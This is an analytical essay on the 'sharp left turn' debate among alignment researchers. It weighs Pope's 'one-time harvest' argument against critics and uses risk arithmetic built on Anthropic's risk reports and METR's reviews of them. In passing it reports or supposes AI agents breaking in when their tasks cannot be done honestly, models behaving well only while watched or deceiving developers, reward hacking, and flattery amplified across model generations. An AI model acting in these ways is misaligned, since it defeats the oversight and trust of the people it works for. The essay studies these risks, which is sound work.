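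Byrnes said that Claude's niceness is no evidence either way about future, more powerful AI, because he expects that AI to work on different principles. This seems too strong, even on his own account. Companies have been adding more of the training that he thinks makes models ruthless, so each new model that stays cooperative is some evidence of how much of that training a model can undergo without becoming ruthless. Byrnes partly concedes this when he says that early models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o3, showed some ruthlessness and that the companies have since learned to limit the damage.

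The interview took place before the July break-ins, which look more like what he was worried about. The break-ins also show the limits of Shapira's observation. He gave Claude Code tasks it could complete honestly, while the OpenAI agents had tasks they couldn't. An agent that stops after it succeeds may behave quite differently when it can't succeed.

### Low risk, and the reason for it

Anthropic publishes assessments of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, the company had raised its estimate to "low".

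Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do much harm without anybody noticing. It also argues that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. One reason it gives is experience with earlier Anthropic models. Soares warned against this inference, from systems before the turn to systems that may be closer to it. The report lists among its own limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

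METR reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the best guess was low risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

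The reviewers acknowledge that their review also has limits. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

Some simple arithmetic shows why both sides can quote this finding. Treat the risk as the chance that a model is badly misaligned, multiplied by the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. Two quite different situations give the same answer:

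likely misaligned but weak: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

unlikely to be misaligned but fairly strong: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a later model is strong enough for the second number to be 0.5 in both cases, and that the chance of misalignment hasn't changed:

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

The two risks began equal, but one is now a hundred times as large as the other. METR's review concludes that the product was small in July 2026, mainly on the grounds that the second number was small. It doesn't state how large the first number was.

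A critic of the sharp left turn can fairly point out that independent evaluators with a record of finding faults reviewed the company's case and agreed that a catastrophe was unlikely. The evaluators thought the evidence wasn't good enough to justify relying on alignment training, but they didn't conclude that the training had failed. And if ability grows gradually, there will be time to collect better evidence before anyone needs it.

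A defender can reply that this safety depends on the models' weakness, which is the one source of safety that AI companies are working hard to remove, and that they are using AI to do it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece published in November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

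## Which premises the one-time-harvest argument reaches

If today's models are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, their continued safety depends largely on how fast they gain those abilities. The one-time-harvest argument is directly relevant to that speed, because AI has no second human record to train on and so can't get a second gain of that kind.

The source-independent version of the sharp left turn makes no claim about where new abilities come from, so showing that one source is exhausted isn't enough to refute it. It has four premises: an AI system comes to reason well about almost anything, this happens abruptly, the values that training gave the system fail to carry over to its new abilities, and people can't correct the failure in time. Krakovna and colleagues treat abruptness as optional, but it belongs on the list because much of the dispute has been about it.

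### Four premises

A model that has read much of what people have written starts out knowing something about nearly every field, so the harvest is, if anything, a reason to expect broad ability early. The argument does remove one reason to expect that a small improvement in design will suddenly make an AI good at everything, since Pope traces human breadth to centuries of science and not to a late change in the brain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), argued from the same history that if people became general through scaffolding and repeated redesign, AIs should become more general too, because developers give them plenty of both. His prediction that AIs will become general is compatible with Pope's denial that they will do so suddenly, and the premise requires only that they become general.

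The harvest argument most weakens the premise that capability gains will be abrupt. Humans were the observed case of an abrupt gain, and if a billionfold reserve of wasted learning explains that case, anyone who expects another has to say what reserve it would draw on. For example, one missing skill might be holding back many others, or a lab might have computing power that a technical problem stops it from using. Either could produce an abrupt gain even if there is no second reserve of wasted learning.

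Another argument for gradual progress does not depend on the one-time harvest. A reader of *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. A 10 percent gain in accuracy would then need 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as much computing power. The reader expected each model to be a modest step beyond the last, which would let developers notice what was missing and add it. But the estimate covers only improvement through more pretraining, and the reader acknowledged that AI improving AI could undermine the argument.

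The harvest argument doesn't bear on whether trained values carry over. Even if pretraining collects human knowledge once and abilities then improve gradually for 20 years, the system could still have the wrong goal at the end if training never separated the intended goal from a rival that earned the same reward. This is easy to miss because Millidge's case for trained values also starts from the fact that pretraining takes in the human record. But his case depends on what that record contains about right and wrong, and it would be just as strong if there were a second record to learn from.

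Pope's essay also discusses human values and genetic fitness, but in a separate passage. In a comment under Mowshowitz's response, he said he had "somewhat awkwardly" shoehorned it in.

The harvest argument supports the hope of correcting a failure in time only where speed is the obstacle. *Is there a culture overhang* speculatively suggests that people might find it unexpectedly easy to keep up with AI once it passes the limits of human culture and slows down. That would depend on how well AI's later output suits human minds. Soares also doubts that people will cope because almost nobody seems to him to be working on the hard parts of alignment, and having more time would not by itself change that. He regards alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem, of a size that humanity has managed before. But he thinks people probably have to master it before they have spent much time with generally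 intelligent systems, because he expects a fatal accident within a few years of building them.

| Premise | Effect of the harvest argument | Grounds it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning arrives | Removes one support, the sudden breadth of human ability | Many kinds of training teach the same habits of thought |
| It arrives abruptly | Weakens it considerably | AI doing AI research, a missing skill, unused computing power |
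| Trained values fail to carry over | Does not touch it | Rival goals that earn the same reward, raters' mistakes |
| People can't correct the failure in time | Weakens it where speed was the obstacle | Inattention, deception, work that people can't follow |

The argument refutes none of the four.

### Pope's two routes to fast progress

Pope didn't rest his whole case on the harvest. The second half of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asks what would happen if AI progress became very fast anyway, which he thinks it might. He describes two routes:

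1. **AI doing AI research.** AIs help to improve AI, which makes them better at helping. Pope expects progress to bend sharply upward around the time their contributions exceed those of people.
2. **AI seeking new training data.** AIs deliberately gather data that will give them useful abilities.

He thinks AI research by AIs has little in common with the jump in human capabilities, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. Gathering data is more like culture, since what one generation produces becomes material for the next, but he doesn't think there is any wasted learning for it to recover.

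He draws four conclusions from this. Progress would be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither route suddenly releases an optimizer thousands of times faster than anything before it. It would be easier to manage, because researchers can already experiment on early forms of both processes. The gains would be less general, because a system would need new data to become competent in a new field. Finally, alignment techniques would mostly keep working.

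Mowshowitz asked why AI research by AIs wouldn't speed things up by orders of magnitude. An AI that matched a human researcher could work at machine speed in many copies. He pointed out that Jan Leike, then one of OpenAI's leading alignment researchers, was planning on something like this so that alignment research could keep pace. Even if AIs took over the work one role at a time, Mowshowitz expected the transition to take a few years at most. That seemed sharp enough to him, since the information age had lasted decades, industrial civilization centuries and farming millennia.

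Some invented numbers show how both of them could be right. Let people contribute 1 unit of research a year, while AIs contribute 0.1 in the first year and twice as much each year after that:

fourth year: 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

fifth year: 1 + 1.6 = 2.6

ninth year: 1 + 25.6 = 26.6

AIs overtake people between the fourth and fifth years, when total research grows by 44 percent. This is a bend, as Pope predicted, and the total never doubles in a single year. But by the ninth year it is about 24 times the first year's total. That growth will seem gradual to someone who compares one year with the next, but not to someone who has to rewrite the safety rules every five years.

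### Why the data route worries Pope more

Pope considers the data route riskier because he thinks models get their values mostly from their data. He expects that changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, would make very little difference to how nice a language model is, while changing the data could matter a great deal. An AI that chooses its own data might therefore drift away from values that people can live with.

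He still thinks developers can manage the risk. Training a model to do something in one situation directly makes it do similar things in similar situations, which is fairly predictable. Models also already learn from an enormous variety of internet text. He argues that if any given part of it were likely to ruin alignment techniques, those techniques wouldn't work on current models.

That second argument proves less than it seems to. Text that is harmless when mixed with other training data may do harm when a model trains on it alone at the end of training, as Betley and colleagues later found with insecure code. An AI that chose its own training data might well choose a narrow set.

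Pope is less sure about indirect effects, especially when current models write the data for future ones. Suppose a model flatters people slightly, and the text it selects makes its successor flatter them 20 percent more. After ten such rounds, the flattery would be about 6.2 times as strong (1.2¹⁰), though no single round looked alarming. If the selection instead removed a tenth of the flattery each round, about a third would remain. The outcome depends on whether the judge that selects the text shares the fault. Mowshowitz worried that in Pope's learning loop, a new model would inherit its judge's flaws and might amplify them.

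Pope also expects that an AI can refine its existing data only so far before it has to run new experiments, just as scientific theory stalls without observations.

### Eight techniques and eleven advances

To support his claim that alignment techniques would survive AI research by AIs, Pope lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. He says he doesn't expect catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance.

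The techniques include training on human ratings, and Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites text to fit written principles and then trains on the result. Some use language models to write tests of a model's behavior, and others supervise the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Most of the advances make training more efficient or more stable. One is a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. Another stores a model's numbers in eight bits. A third, RETRO, lets a model look up passages in a large database as it works.

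Pope expects some trouble when training on human ratings is combined with RETRO. Settings that suited the old design may not suit the new one, and anyone analyzing the model must also account for the lookup mechanism. But he expects ordinary engineering to fix this without developers having to abandon ratings and start again. He adds that the researchers behind the advances weren't even trying to keep old alignment techniques working.

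He makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. A method for reading one type of network may be useless on another, which is one reason he is skeptical of relying on such methods for alignment. He still values them for the evidence they give about what SGD tends to build. In one study he cites, researchers disabled the parts of a model that copied a person's name into a sentence, and other parts that normally did something else began copying it instead. The exception could make it harder to correct failures in time. If a system had learned to behave well only while someone was watching, its developers would want to look inside it, but their existing methods might not work on a new design.

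The 88 judgments are predictions, and Pope didn't present them as test results. He said measuring the interference was very important, and suggested picking a technique and an advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Testing pairs would be a good start, but a technique might remain effective with each advance alone and fail when several are combined, and a new model can adopt any of the 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 combinations of the eleven advances.

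The list also predates large-scale training on verifiable rewards, which is a different kind of advance from eight-bit storage. Anthropic's 2025 experiment with reward hacking shows that such training can interfere with trained values. But a simple change of instructions prevented most of the damage, and that fix looks very much like the ordinary engineering Pope had in mind, so the experiment gives some support to each side.

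Engineering takes time, however. Suppose each advance requires a week of repairs to the alignment techniques. If people produce 11 advances a year, the repairs take 11 weeks. If AIs produce 11 advances a week, the repairs fall another 10 weeks behind every week, unless AIs do the repairs as well. This can happen even if no pair interferes catastrophically.

### Whether the survey assumes its conclusion

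Mowshowitz objected that the techniques in the survey had worked on systems of roughly similar ability. He and others expect them to fail because systems become much more capable, a cause the survey doesn't examine. He was harsher about Pope's hope of learning from experiments on current systems, writing that it "assumes the conclusion" to suppose that results from before AIs are dangerously general will apply afterward.

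Pope replied in the discussion under the response that Mowshowitz had mistaken the purpose of the survey. He wasn't arguing that alignment is easy in general. He was examining one cause, AIs doing AI research, and asking whether it would *itself* break alignment. If AIs do the same kind of research as people, only faster, then the record of how human advances have affected alignment techniques is the right one to project forward, and that record looks good. He allowed that fast progress might still lead to misalignment by a longer path, which he wrote out as a chain:

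fast progress → capabilities → something else → misalignment

This answer clears up the misunderstanding, but it also concedes the point that matters to defenders of the source-independent version. They think that, later in the chain, sufficient ability brings out the failure however the system acquired that ability. The "something else" might be a new option to resist, or the system's reflection on its own goals. Pope's survey examines whether the research method does damage on the way to higher ability, so it could be right about all 88 pairs without affecting their claim.

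Mowshowitz accepted that he had read the survey too broadly, but he fairly asked why Pope would say that techniques "already generalize" if he didn't mean that they would keep working in future. Pope did mean to project a trend, so the survey has to be some evidence about the future. Mowshowitz had already granted this when he called it "not zero evidence", because the opposite result was possible and would have been bad news. The charge of assuming the conclusion is therefore too strong, since an argument that could have come out the other way may be weak but isn't circular.

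How weak this evidence is depends on whether the sample included the feared cause. A model that can't tell when it is being observed can't fail by exploiting the difference, so its good results are little evidence of how a model that can tell will behave. One could improve the survey by adding ability as a third variable. An experimenter would train one ordinary model and 11 others that each include an advance, apply all eight techniques to each, and repeat this at three levels of ability, for a total of 12 × 8 × 3 = 288 runs. If interference grew with ability, defenders would have evidence from AI rather than from apes. If it shrank, Pope's trend would deserve more trust, at least up to the highest level tested.

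In the same discussion, Mowshowitz said he expects that large enough advances in capability will break alignment under every known technique. A reader answered that nearly all the evidence pointed the other way, since more capable systems had been easier to work with and the old techniques usually worked better on them. Another participant wondered whether this would still hold for a system that was deceiving its developers. The participant also described a less exotic failure. If developers train every model against the same imperfect reward model for the same length of time, a more capable model may exploit the reward model's errors further and end up worse than a weaker one. Stopping training earlier would probably fix this, but the developers would first have to notice the problem.

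### What abruptness is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much the harvest argument could change someone's estimate of the risk. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a probability of 0.8 that general reasoning arrives, 0.5 that trained values then fail to carry over, and 0.5 that the arrival is abrupt. If values fail, the chance of great harm is 0.8 after an abrupt arrival and 0.3 after a gradual one, because people have longer to put things right. Then:

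risk = 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22

Now let the harvest argument persuade this person that an abrupt arrival is unlikely, so that its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1:

0.8 × 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

The risk falls by about a third. Suppose instead that abruptness stays at 0.5 and someone shows that trained values usually hold, which brings the probability of their failing down to 0.1:

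0.8 × 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.08 × 0.55 = 0.044

This cuts the risk by four fifths. The difference arises because every path to harm in the calculation requires a failure of values, but only some involve an abrupt arrival. Even if an abrupt arrival were impossible, the risk would still be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The result changes a great deal if people nearly always correct gradual failures. Let the chance of harm after a gradual arrival be 0.02 instead of 0.3:

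| | Harm 0.3 if gradual | Harm 0.02 if gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0.22 | 0.164 |
| Abrupt arrival cut to 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.039 |
| Failure of values cut to 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.033 |

If developers can keep gradual failures under control, removing most of the abruptness helps almost as much as removing most of the failures of values. The harvest argument therefore matters much more to readers who trust developers to fix slow problems. This may explain why Pope's readers disagree so widely about how much he achieved, since they can accept the same account of culture and still differ over what developers would do with ten years' warning.

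Byrnes is among the less trusting. He is happy with how people use AI now, when a person can reconsider what they want at each step, but he doesn't expect this to last. He also objects to plans that count on AI multiplying alignment research tenfold or replacing the researchers. He thinks only an AI capable of open-ended learning could do that, and researchers would need to have aligned such an AI already. A 50 percent boost to their research would be a safer assumption.

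The calculation assumes that values are equally likely to fail whether the arrival is abrupt or gradual. If they instead fail with probability 0.7 after an abrupt arrival and 0.3 after a gradual one, with harm at its earlier values of 0.8 and 0.3, the starting risk is 0.26. Cutting abruptness to 0.1 then lowers the risk to 0.11. The harvest argument matters more here because an abrupt arrival increases both the chance that values fail and the harm. But Pope's view that techniques survive either of his routes is a reason to doubt that abruptness makes values more likely to fail, so the better his survey is, the less his explanation of the human jump contributes.

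### Talking past each other

Pope and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they use "sharp left turn" differently. Pope defines it as a sudden increase in generality that also breaks alignment that previously held, so fast progress alone doesn't count. Mowshowitz cares about whether the change is enough to break alignment. He also uses the phrase more loosely, saying that people take left turns all the time, whenever they get new options and the knowledge to use them. A good argument against suddenness is therefore a good argument against the sharp left turn as Pope defines it, but it matters little under Mowshowitz's usage.

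But critics sometimes claim more than the argument supports under any definition. One reader who sided with Pope wrote that very pessimistic views could be almost entirely ruled out just because evolution provides no evidence for the turn. In the calculation above, that would mean moving from 0.22 to nearly zero, when the argument only supports moving to 0.14. The remaining risk might be low, but critics have to argue for that separately.

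Pope is more careful, though he comes close to this when he says that people usually justify the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment by pointing to humans. In the post Pope was answering, Soares gave another justification, which Pope's essay doesn't address: competence pushes systems toward the same methods of thinking without constraining their goals. Pope does offer reasons to expect trained values to last, and these could be strong enough to win the argument, but they are about AI training and don't depend on the story about culture.

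Defenders make the reverse mistake when they give up the human case but keep the numerical estimate it helped them reach. Mowshowitz said that if people left out evolution, listeners would think they were making a giant leap. This is harmless as a remark about teaching, but awkward for anyone who says the argument never needed evolution, because a listener who accepts Pope's explanation will see the same giant leap.

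Suppose a defender began with the estimates in the calculation and based the 0.5 for abruptness largely on human history. If Pope convinces them, they should lower the risk from 0.22 to near 0.14. If they keep it at 0.22, they are still relying on the analogy. If the examples of apes and condoms had also helped persuade them that trained values fail, they should lower that estimate too, say from 0.5 to 0.4, which would bring the risk to about 0.11.

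Byrnes does fairly well on this test. He gave up evolution as a model of AI development, built a different argument, and draws only tentative conclusions from it. He doesn't assume that an AI could learn without limit and still apply its powers only to the task it was given, but he doesn't rule it out either. Overall he leans toward pessimism, while adding "who knows". Still, his story about Ev is persuasive because of what actually happened to humans, so it isn't evidence independent of human history, even though it doesn't rely on the original jump that Pope explained.

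A commenter on *A lens on the sharp left turn* noticed a similar mismatch over slack, the room a learning process has before something corrects it. People on Pope's side would concede if there turned out to be a lot of slack, but people on Soares's side wouldn't concede if there were very little, because they doubt that developers could or would use the control this gave them. The commenter suggests asking anyone in the debate which of three things they mean: how much slack there is, whether people are willing to act on it, or whether they are able to.
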